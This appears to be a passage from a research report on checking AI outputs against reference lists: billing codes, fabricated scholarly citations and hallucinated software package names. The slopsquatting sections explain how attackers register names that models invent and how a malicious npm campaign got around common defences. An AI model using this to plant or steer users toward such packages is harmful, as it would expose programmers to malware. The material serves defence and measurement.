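The linear algebra figure makes the model's calculations look worse than they were, because 13 of the 22 programs took inputs or returned outputs in a different form from the reference. In a separate test of ten tasks, only two programs matched at first, but seven did once Rath adapted the test to each program's inputs and outputs. A compiler still can't use a program that takes different inputs from the ones it expects. Rath reports these tests only for SmolLM2, so the study doesn't show which system wrote more correct programs, only which wrote more valid ones.

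### An illustrative case with 10,000 outputs

This invented example shows how the choice of response to a failed check changes the number of hidden errors. Suppose a system produces 10,000 codes, of which 9,300 are right, 300 are on the list but wrong, and 400 are not on the list. A membership check stops the 400 codes that are not on the list but passes the 300 wrong codes that are.

Suppose also that a mask or a retry would turn 60% of the 400 into correct codes and the rest into codes that are on the list but wrong, while a reviewer would code 95% of the 400 correctly.

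| Response to the 400 | Right codes | Hidden errors | Missing codes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 9,300 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Mask or retry | 9,540 | 460 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a reviewer | 9,680 | 320 | 0 | 400 |

Masking or retrying gets more codes right than discarding, but it also produces the most hidden errors. It is better than discarding only if a hidden error does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a missing code.

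Deferral prevents 140 hidden errors but requires 400 reviews. It therefore saves money when a hidden error costs more than about 2.9 times as much as a review. If a review costs $5, that threshold is about $14.

In general, if a retry corrects a share a of the failed cases and a reviewer corrects a share b, deferring to the reviewer is worthwhile when a hidden error costs more than 1/(b − a) reviews. The number of failed cases and the 300 errors that the check missed both cancel out. The table shows the threshold for other assumptions.

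| Retry gets right | Reviewer gets 80% right | Reviewer gets 95% right | Reviewer gets 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 reviews | 1.5 reviews | 1.4 reviews |
| 60% | 5.0 reviews | 2.9 reviews | 2.6 reviews |
| 90% | Never pays | 20 reviews | 11 reviews |

The result depends heavily on how often a retry is right, which is also the least certain figure. If nonexistent codes were random slips, a retry should be right about as often as the model's other listed codes, 97% of the time (9,300 of 9,600), and would beat the reviewer. But models probably produce nonexistent codes more often in cases that are hard for them, as Rath's small gain from retries suggests. A retry also can't find the right code if it is missing from the list. A hospital could estimate how often retries are right by having an expert code a few hundred failed cases and comparing the answers with those from retries.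 It should also measure its reviewers' accuracy, since 95% may be too high for people who review hundreds of cases a day.

If a hospital records which codes failed the first check, a reviewer can concentrate on those codes after the retry. In the example, 160 of the 400 retried codes are wrong, or 40%, compared with 3% of the codes that passed the first time. Without that record, the 460 errors are scattered among 10,000 codes that all look equally sound.

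Neither the record nor deferral helps with the 300 wrong codes that were on the list from the start. They make up 94% of the hidden errors that remain after deferral, and a reviewer who receives only cases that fail the check never sees them.

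## False alarms and missed fabrications in citation checks

A membership check on billing codes rarely makes mistakes, because a valid code matches a listed entry exactly. Scholarly references are harder to check. Authors shorten titles, abbreviate names and cite early drafts of papers whose titles later changed, and no database lists every publication. Software that checks references therefore has to accept approximate matches, and it sometimes flags real works and accepts invented ones.

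False alarms and missed fabrications now have consequences. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), two large AI conferences, ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, checked references automatically and passed the flagged ones to human reviewers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reports that arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references.

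### How a reference checker works

Most checkers follow roughly these steps, each of which can add errors:

1. The software extracts the reference list from the paper, usually from a PDF, and splits each reference into authors, title, year and other fields. Text from a PDF can lose its spaces or include pieces of a table. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that a common extraction program sometimes recovered only about 10 references from papers with 50, because it missed those on later pages.
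2. It looks for an identifier, such as a DOI or an arXiv number. If it copies too much or too little text, a correct identifier appears not to exist.
3. It looks up the identifier and compares the title on record with the cited one. The lookup can fail because a server does not respond, and authors sometimes attach the wrong DOI to a real work.
4. If the identifier does not confirm the reference, the software searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. These often lack theses, technical reports and workshop papers.
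5. It scores the closest title it finds and accepts the reference if the score reaches a threshold. A low threshold accepts more inventions, and a high one rejects more real works.

The score usually comes from the edit distance d between the two titles:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

Sakai and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9, as does *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). At that level, an 80-character title can differ from the real one by eight characters. Changing "image" to "video" takes five edits, so a title with that change would score 0.94 and pass, although it may describe a paper that does not exist.

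The threshold can also reject a real paper. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited AugMix, a well-known paper, under a slightly wrong title that leaves out "data processing" and adds "under data shift". The wrong title scores only about 0.58 against the right one. It probably came from the "cite" button of a website that hosts the paper.

Xu and colleagues tested their threshold on references from published papers and on references that 13 language models wrote on request. Only 0.4% of the published references scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of the models' references. The threshold separates the two groups well, but a 0.4% false alarm rate across the 2.2 million references they later checked would still mean about 8,800 false alarms.

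### How 17% became 0.14%

An audit of 50 survey papers about large language models is the clearest example of a checker creating the problem it was meant to measure. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the surveys' citations could not be traced to anything. A reader's question about how this figure fitted with others in the paper led the author to re-examine the work. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) presented the correction that November.

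The first audit read the references from PDFs. It recovered 5,514 citations from 34 papers and none from the other 16. Its rule for recognising a DOI did not reliably stop at the end of the DOI. When the PDF text had lost the space after a DOI, the software attached the next words to it, failed to find the result and reported the DOI as made up. Of the 154 links reported as broken, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had lost their endings.

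For the re-audit, İlter used the source files for the surveys' PDFs. These files contained 9,281 references from all 50 papers. İlter then traced each of the 939 citations labeled "phantoms" in the first audit.

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| References that the new software confirmed as the cited work | 652 |
| Real works with a faulty identifier, non-scholarly sources or references it could not check | 42 |
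| References that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference, probably from tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

None of the 939 was a fabrication. İlter eventually found 13 fabrications in the surveys, but nine were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing.

The new audit excluded 269 references that were non-scholarly or could not be checked, leaving 9,012. The software confirmed 8,645 of these and found 41 real works with faulty identifiers. İlter judged the other 326 by hand and found 13 fabrications, or 0.14% of the 9,012 (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

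Even with clean text, 90% of the automatic first pass's alarms were false, and it missed 62% of the fabrications. It flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, either because it found nothing similar or because the identifier belonged to another work and it could not find the title. Only five of the 49 were fabrications. The other eight fabrications were among 277 "partial matches", whose titles had similarity scores of 50% to 85% with a real title.

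The 0.14% figure also has weaknesses. An AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts, no second person checked them independently, and İlter judged 280 of the 326 doubtful references without searching for them individually. The rate would be 0.19% if the four unresolved cases were all fabrications. More importantly, the software accepted any reference whose title scored at least 85%, regardless of the cited authors. İlter compared authors only for the 326 doubtful references, so the 8,645 confirmed ones could include real titles with invented authors.

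### References assembled from real parts

Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter reports were *chimeric references*, İlter's term for citations that combine parts of real works into a publication that does not exist. One cited a real method called REPE but gave the wrong title, authors and conference, and its DOI had the right format for the conference it named. A reader who recognised the method would have had little reason to doubt the rest.

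Two of the nine gave the correct arXiv number for the work they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a paper on how models can improve their own answers, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. The number leads to a real paper on the right subject, so a membership check on the identifier would pass the citation. Catching the error requires a content check of the title and authors.

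Comparing authors helps only if the software finds the real work first. İlter's second pass searched for the 326 doubtful references and labelled 67 as having a similar title but different authors. Only four of the 67 were fabrications, two of them chimeric. Five other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search did not find the original.

Some fabricated references use the title of a real paper. Denny and colleagues searched research papers on computing education and confirmed 30 fabricated references. Thirteen were wholly invented, and the other 17 had a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. One of these gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. A checker that compares only titles, as Xu and colleagues' does, would accept all 17.

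Wholly invented works appear to be more common at NeurIPS. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers accepted in 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes the results as 66% wholly invented, 27% partly corrupted and 4% carrying the identifier of a real work. The mix depends partly on how researchers search, because searching for titles that don't exist misses citations that give a real title with false authors.

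Checking authors more strictly also causes false alarms. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors appeared not to match the database of the ACM, a large computing society. The largest group was 229 references that were correct in the printed papers but wrong in the ACM's data. In one record, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. Let p be the share of references that are fabrications, r the share of fabrications that the checker flags, and f the share of real references that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is then

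pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

At İlter's rate of 0.14%, 10,000 references contain about 14 fabrications, and a checker that catches 90% of them would flag about 13. The number of false alarms depends on f.

| Real references flagged by mistake | False alarms per 10,000 references | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 56% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 93% |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the checker can wrongly flag only about one real reference in 800.

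Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references from AI and security conferences. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references and found that 739 were invalid, 1,301 were real works, and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The software wrongly flagged only about one reference in 1,200, but 71% of its alarms were false because confirmed invalid references were even rarer, at about one in 3,000.

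They also looked for missed cases by checking 400 references that the software had accepted, and found no errors. But that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be some 16,000 missed references.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026) checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and put the system's precision at 91%, which implies roughly 360 false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked. To keep false alarms this rare, the system had to be strict, so it passed flagged references through a series of filters, each of which could also discard real fabrications. The reviewers' test did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

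Another way to reduce false alarms is to count the flags in each paper. Sakai and colleagues flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers from three language-technology conferences and their workshops, then checked the papers by hand.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
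| 5 or more | 49 | 86% |

Errors in reading a PDF seldom produce several flags in the same paper, while fabrications often come in groups. But most of the papers that contained a fabrication had only one or two flags. A conference that checked only papers with four or more flags would review 77 papers instead of 2,950, but would find only 59 of the 295 with a fabrication.

A checker can also report uncertainty. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, criticise commercial tools that label every reference either real or fake. Their own tool has a middle category for unresolved cases, such as nicknames and non-academic sources. References in this category still need checking, and in İlter's audit they would have included most of the fabrications, but using it avoids accusing an author just because a search failed.

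### Tests of the available tools

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
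| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often (75%) than problematic ones (73%), so its flags were of no use in this test. The other tools did better, but even HalluCiteChecker, which raised the fewest false alarms, flagged 28% of the sound references. If these rates held where only 0.14% of references are fabrications, fewer than one in 300 of any tool's alarms would be correct.

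These results probably do not hold in general, because the test used only three documents and HalRef was designed for papers in one conference's format. The "problematic" label covered wrong DOIs and outdated publication details as well as fabricated citations. RefChecker reports minor discrepancies as warnings, and some of these may have been counted as false alarms. The test provides stronger evidence that a person needs to check the results of all five tools than that any one tool is best.

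*CiteAudit*, a much larger benchmark by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), has two parts. The first contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which the researchers made by altering verified references, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, adding a nonexistent author or changing the year. The second contains 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones from real manuscripts. The table shows the share of fakes each system caught and the share of real references it wrongly flagged.

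| System | Altered set: caught | Altered set: false alarms | Real manuscripts: caught | Real manuscripts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own tool | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are a good stand-in for real errors, partly because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. But that comparison leaves out false alarms on real references. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% in the altered set to 47% in actual manuscripts, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to almost half. Someone who chose a tool using only the altered set would have picked GPT-5.2 for its perfect record with real references, then found it unusable on actual manuscripts.

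The general-purpose models are also at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues found that these models did not reliably search the web even when the prompt told them to, whereas the researchers' own tool always searches for a reference it has not already verified. Newer models may search more dependably.

The benchmark treats a reference as fake if any main field doesn't match, so a real paper with one wrong author counts as fake. It allows some differences in name format and between preprints and their published versions. In its set of real manuscripts, 14% of references are fake, and 75% of the winning tool's alarms were correct. If 0.14% of references were fabricated and the tool's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

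### Measuring the rise without naming the fakes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how the share of references with no matching title changed over time, which avoids the problem of false alarms because no individual reference is classified. Checkers failed to match some references long before language models were used, because of formatting errors and gaps in the databases. If that background rate stays constant, any later increase should come from fabrications. For example, a rise in unmatched references from 1.0% to 1.4% would suggest that 0.4% of all references are fabricated, even though most of the unmatched ones are real.

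The study covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. An initial search matched 95.1% of them. The researchers then used a small language model to remove non-academic sources and re-extract misread titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search on Google Scholar reduced it further. The share still unmatched was stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. In August 2025, it was above its old level.

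| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in these collections for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

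This design would have exposed the mistake in İlter's first audit. Surveys written before ChatGPT would have had similar problems with lost spaces and broken identifiers, so most of the 17% would have appeared in the background rate too.

The method cannot show which references are fabrications, and it depends on the background rate staying constant. If authors cited more material that the databases don't cover, the estimate would count it as fabricated. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports their interpretation. They also accept a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented work that enough authors copy counts as real.

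In most affected papers, only a small share of references had no match. Although two surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabrications in İlter's results, they had 336 and 194 references, so only about 2% of each list was fabricated. A reviewer who checked ten random references from either survey would have had about a one in five chance of picking at least one fabrication.

### Why the published rates differ

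The table below gives the main results for papers published in 2025 or later. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem developed RefChecker and used it to produce the highest conference figure, reported in *Phantom References* (2026).

| Study | What it counts | Papers covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Works with a mismatched identifier and a title in no database | Biomedical, 2025 | 1 in 458 papers |
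| Ansari | Known fabrications | NeurIPS 2025 | About 1% of papers |
| Xu and colleagues | Untraceable works and seriously wrong titles or other details | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% of papers |
| Denny and colleagues | Provably false details | Main US computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | Untraceable works, or at least two key details wrong | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% of papers |
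| Russinovich and colleagues | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% of papers have at least two |
| İlter | Works that do not exist as cited | 50 surveys of language models | 0.14% of references, 8% of papers |

Much of the variation in fabrication rates comes from whether they are calculated per reference or per paper. İlter found 13 fabricated references in 50 surveys that averaged 186 references each, a rate of 0.14% per reference. Four of the surveys contained at least one fabrication, a rate of 8% per paper. Rates per paper are higher wherever reference lists are longer.

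Estimates also depend on definitions and search methods. For NeurIPS 2025, Russinovich and colleagues report a rate about five times Ansari's 1%, even though they count only papers with at least two bad references. They searched the proceedings systematically and included wrong author lists, while Ansari classified 100 known cases, so the 1% is a minimum. But the higher figure includes "likely" fabrications, some of which may be real works that the software could not find.

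Not every invalid reference comes from a language model. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. Ordinary carelessness and hard-to-find sources might therefore account for more than half of the 2025 rate. Topaz and colleagues also could not determine the cause of the fabrications they found, and mention organised fraud as a possibility. None of these studies tests whether a real work supports the sentence that cites it. A lookup has the same limit, since it cannot detect a real court case cited for a point it does not support.

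The estimates disagree most for PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both studied. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper and found an average of 1.4 fabrications in each affected paper. If those averages held in 2025, when one paper in 458 was affected, about 0.008% of references were fabrications. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% is more than 30 times as high.

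Topaz and colleagues probably undercounted invented references. They checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which excluded 23% of the total, and invented works are probably less likely to have either identifier. Their filters removed further cases. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their estimate could be too high because it would also count any growth in real works missing from the databases. The true rate is probably between the two estimates. Checking by hand a few thousand unmatched PubMed Central references without identifiers, half from before 2023 and half from 2025, would narrow the range considerably.

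## Missing, outdated and malicious entries in the list

A reference checker cannot distinguish a real thesis from an invented one if no citation database covers it. Drug and code lists also have gaps, and some keep entries that are no longer valid. Constrained decoding and membership checks both treat the list as correct, so they exclude valid items that it omits and allow invalid ones that it contains.

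### When the right entry is missing

Suppose a hospital loads a new copy of RxNorm every month, and a doctor prescribes a drug that reached the market last week. A mask built from the hospital's copy forces the model to name another drug, unless the model can abstain. With a lookup, the model can write the right name, but the software reports it as missing from the list.

If the list lacks the right entry in 1% of 10,000 cases, a mask without an abstention option produces 100 wrong entries that look valid. A lookup instead raises up to 100 false alarms, one for each case where the model had the right answer. Someone has to spend time on each false alarm but can still see the drug's name and confirm that it exists. The lookup loses this advantage if the system responds to a failed check by retrying or substituting the closest match.

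### Yearly editions and retired codes

A system that keeps using the previous edition of ICD-10-CM after 1 October 2026 lacks the 190 new codes and still includes the 30 deleted ones. Its mask blocks the new codes and allows the deleted ones, and a later lookup in the same edition makes the same errors. Insurers then refuse to pay claims that use the deleted codes.

Differences between editions can also make a model look worse than it is. M54.5 was a complete code for low back pain until October 2021, when M54.50, M54.51 and M54.59 replaced it. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, the model lost marks for writing the current code, M54.50, because the answer key had the retired M54.5.

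A code has to be valid on the date of treatment, so the newest edition is not always the right one. If a hospital files a claim in October for a visit in September, it needs the edition that was in force in September. The software should therefore keep several editions and choose between them by treatment date.

Old records can contain codes that have since been retired. For *CPTCoder*, Wang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) compared the codes in 49,341 hospital reports with a recent edition of CPT, the American list of procedure codes, and dropped 10,668 reports (22%) because they contained retired codes. Most of those codes were presumably correct when the hospital assigned them, but a lookup in the current edition would still have flagged them.

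### A list of 365 codes

Developers also shorten lists for convenience. CPT contains more than 10,000 codes, but Wang and colleagues' coding system, which uses constrained decoding, can produce only 365 of them. The paper correctly describes the system's outputs as guaranteed to be valid codes, but if a report describes a procedure outside the 365, the system can only leave it out or give it another procedure's code.

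The tests could not measure how often this happens, because the right code was always on the permitted list. The training reports contained 350 different codes, and the researchers kept only test reports whose codes were among them. They also tested the system on 298 reports from another hospital and added the 15 new codes in those reports to the list. A hospital that installed the system could not be sure that the list contained every code it needed, so it should first count how many of its past claims used codes outside the list.

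### Lists that strangers can add to

An authority decides which billing codes to add, but the main registries for software packages are more open. These packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name, from PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

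An attacker can exploit this by asking a model many programming questions and noting the package names it invents. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads malicious code under it. If the model later suggests that name to a programmer who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack *slopsquatting*.

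Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found a name that could be used in such an attack. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod", into "react-codeshift", which did not exist. The name appeared in October 2025 in a set of instruction files for AI agents. Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 code repositories.

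Eriksen registered the name on 14 January with a harmless package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automated scanners, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions, because unused packages normally get none after the first day. A lookup would have stopped those agents on 13 January but let them through a day later, although the model's mistake was the same.

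### How often models invent package names

The first large measurement of invented package names was Joseph Spracklen's 2024 study, *We Have a Package for You!*, which generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures below come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026.

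| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now does about as well as the commercial ones, but none of the five beat GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 rate. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The study does not cover the strongest models of late 2026 or agents that can search a registry before they answer. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low.

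### What the old lists got wrong

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%. They checked names against the package lists that came with the 2024 study and counted any missing name as invented, including the names of real packages published since then.

For the November version, Churilov queried the live registries. Churilov looked up each name in two different ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all four results agreed. Churilov also compared the date of each package with the date of the model's answer, and still counted a name as invented if someone had created the package after the answer.

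The number of invented mentions across the five models fell by a fifth, from 7,955 to 6,363. Adding up each model's corrections shows where the fall came from.

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Correct import statement for a real package | 906 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 305 |
| Package that already existed | 299 |
| Unclear result or other reason | 82 |

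The age of the lists therefore explains only about a fifth of the correction. More than half came from confusing two kinds of name. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, a program that needs the image-processing package "opencv-python" contains the line "import cv2". The line is correct, but software that looks up "cv2" among the package names will treat it as an error.

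Because of this confusion, Churilov's earlier list of names that all five models invent included 26 names that the models had used only in correct import statements. Removing them and making other corrections reduced the published total from 127 to 104. A name stayed on the list if any model had told the user to install it, because an installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

The 104 shared names account for 42% of all invented mentions. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of all the models. A second model asked to confirm the name may make the same mistake.

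### Who registers the invented names

Churilov found 2,282 different invented package names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. One of the 25 had carried malware, one was reserved by its publisher and one was an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the packages were malicious. Some of the 22 may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out.

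The study also includes an accidental experiment, because Churilov published the list of shared names by mistake on 30 April 2026 and it stayed public until November. By then, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. But the main comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10%, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

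At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Churilov calls such names natural targets for attackers, but attackers can't claim 13 of them because npm replaced the malware with its own placeholders. A lookup would show these names as present, and an installer would fetch a harmless stub. The other ten had been on PyPI, where the packages are gone, so they are a danger only if PyPI lets someone reuse the names.

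Attackers can also publish packages in bulk. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a campaign that put more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The Hacker News (2026) later reported nearly 800, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* reported nearly 850. Despite the first report's title, it is unclear whether the package names came from AI models. OpenSourceMalware says the attackers may have generated them at random.

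The campaign got around two common defences. Cautious users disable the scripts that many packages run during installation, but these packages had no such scripts. The attack started when programmers followed the instructions and loaded a package in their own code. The attackers also spread the packages over many throwaway accounts, so npm could not remove them all by closing one account.

### When half of the flagged names exist

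In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested how much a lookup misses. They gave 300 Python requests to a small Llama model and passed the cases it failed to a larger one. Software looked up each package name on PyPI. If the name existed, a classifier labeled the package as suspicious or not, based mainly on whether PyPI listed any maintainers and a link to the code-hosting site GitHub.

The software flagged 179 package mentions. Of these, 90 used names that existed, so a lookup alone would have passed about half of the mentions that the researchers considered hallucinations.

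That half is probably too high. The software collected names from import statements as well as install commands, and it corrected for import names only when PyPI had no package with that name. The most frequently flagged name was "pil", with 36 of the 90 flags. "PIL" is the correct import name for Pillow, a popular image package, but PyPI also has an entry called "pil". Another 18 flags were for "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", which are also correct import names for well-known packages. If all 54 were correct import statements, the share of flagged names that exist would fall from half to 29%.

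Other features of the test limit what the figure shows. More than a third of the requests were attempts to trick the model into inventing a package, and the researchers did not check each flagged package by hand. PyPI's public data seldom lists maintainers, so small legitimate projects can look suspicious. New legitimate projects can also look suspicious for months after publication.

The problem remains when a model gives one of these names in an install command. On 2 September 2026, Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the study's names on PyPI and found that all four existed. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py". The package called "tabula" formats plain-text tables, and its last release was in 2012. It isn't malicious, but its name is a valid entry for the wrong package.

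### Why existence proves little

A lookup is useful when wrong outputs are unlikely to be on the list. They are more likely to be on a large list, such as PyPI, with 857,000 names, or npm, with 4.2 million. Of the 104 shared invented names in Churilov, 54 differ from a registered name by one character and 81 by at most two.

Attackers make this worse because they can choose which names to add to a package registry, and the names that models invent most often are the most valuable to register. A lookup therefore becomes less reliable for the mistakes that models make most. The editors of a billing code set, by contrast, do not choose new codes based on what models invent.

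Constrained decoding has the same weakness. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mask from all 706,618 names then on PyPI and applied it whenever a model wrote an install command. Across five open models, the mask cut the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3% and 8% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. They state that the guarantee depends on the list being correct and complete. They did not test whether the recommended packages suited the task.

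In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to install Google's Protocol Buffers may write "google-protobuf", which was not on the list. The right name is "protobuf", but a model that has already written "google-" can no longer produce it. If an attacker registered "google-protobuf", the next update of the mask would permit it.

Training a model against the registry carries a similar risk. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) reduced invented package names by 88% with training that rewards names on the registry and penalises all others. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, this training rewards the model for suggesting it. Churilov's results suggest that this would affect few names at present.

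### Snapshots, approved lists, age and ownership

Several defences use more information than a package's current existence. The table shows how each would deal with three kinds of bad package.

| Defence | Invented name that an attacker has just registered | Old package that is wrong for the task | Popular package that an attacker has taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live lookup | Passes | Passes | Passes |
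| Fixed snapshot of names | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Minimum package age | Blocked at first | Passes | Passes |
| Check of the owner | Blocked if the right owner is known | Blocked if the right owner is known | May pass |
| Approved list with fixed versions | Blocked | Blocked if reviewers restrict its use | Blocked if approval came before the attack |

A *fixed snapshot* is a copy of the list from a particular day. A snapshot from April 2026 would have blocked all 25 invented names that people registered after Churilov's test, while a live lookup in November would have found them. But a snapshot also blocks legitimate new packages. Churilov's older lists wrongly flagged 161 existing names, though a few were only placeholders. PyPI has grown by about 150,000 names since Liu and colleagues built their mask, so even a fairly recent snapshot needs regular updates. Each update should exclude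 names that are too new for anyone to have examined.

A minimum age does this automatically. If a company refuses packages less than a month old, for example, the registry and security firms have a month to find malware. The rule would have blocked the August campaign's packages during their first weeks. It doesn't stop an attacker who registers a name and waits, or block a package like "tabula", which has been on PyPI for more than a decade.

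A package's age and popularity are also weak evidence that its latest version is safe. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that malware spread through more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. These were established packages with the right names, so checking names alone would not have caught any of them. To guard against such attacks, a company has to lock each package to an exact version and check the downloaded files against a stored checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents.

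Ownership offers stronger protection where the registry enforces it. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, and nobody else can publish under it. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package called "@opentelemetry/auto", but an outsider cannot register that name because the prefix "@opentelemetry" is already owned, so the installation fails. PyPI has no such prefixes, so a user there has to check who published a package. A link to a well-known project is weak evidence, because attackers can add one to their own packages.

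Registries can also make mistakes about who may publish. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in a feature that lets developers publish packages directly from their code repositories. An ownership check might have accepted a malicious version of any of the 1,500 packages, because the name and the apparent publisher would both have been correct.

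An approved list gives a company the most control, since someone examines each package and version before anyone can install it. It suits a bank better than a researcher who tries new tools every week. Because the list is much shorter than the registry, it also has the same problem as the 365 procedure codes. The model therefore must be able to abstain, and programmers need a quick way to request a new package, or they will install unchecked ones.

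## Checking that a listed entry is the right one

Most entries on a list are wrong for any particular case, even when the list itself is perfect. A content check can catch a wrong entry only if it uses both the entry's meaning and the requirements of the case.

| Entry | Information about the entry | Information about the case |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Conditions it treats | Patient's diagnoses |
| Billing code | Official description | Doctor's note |
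| Legal citation | Text of the decision | Claim in the brief |
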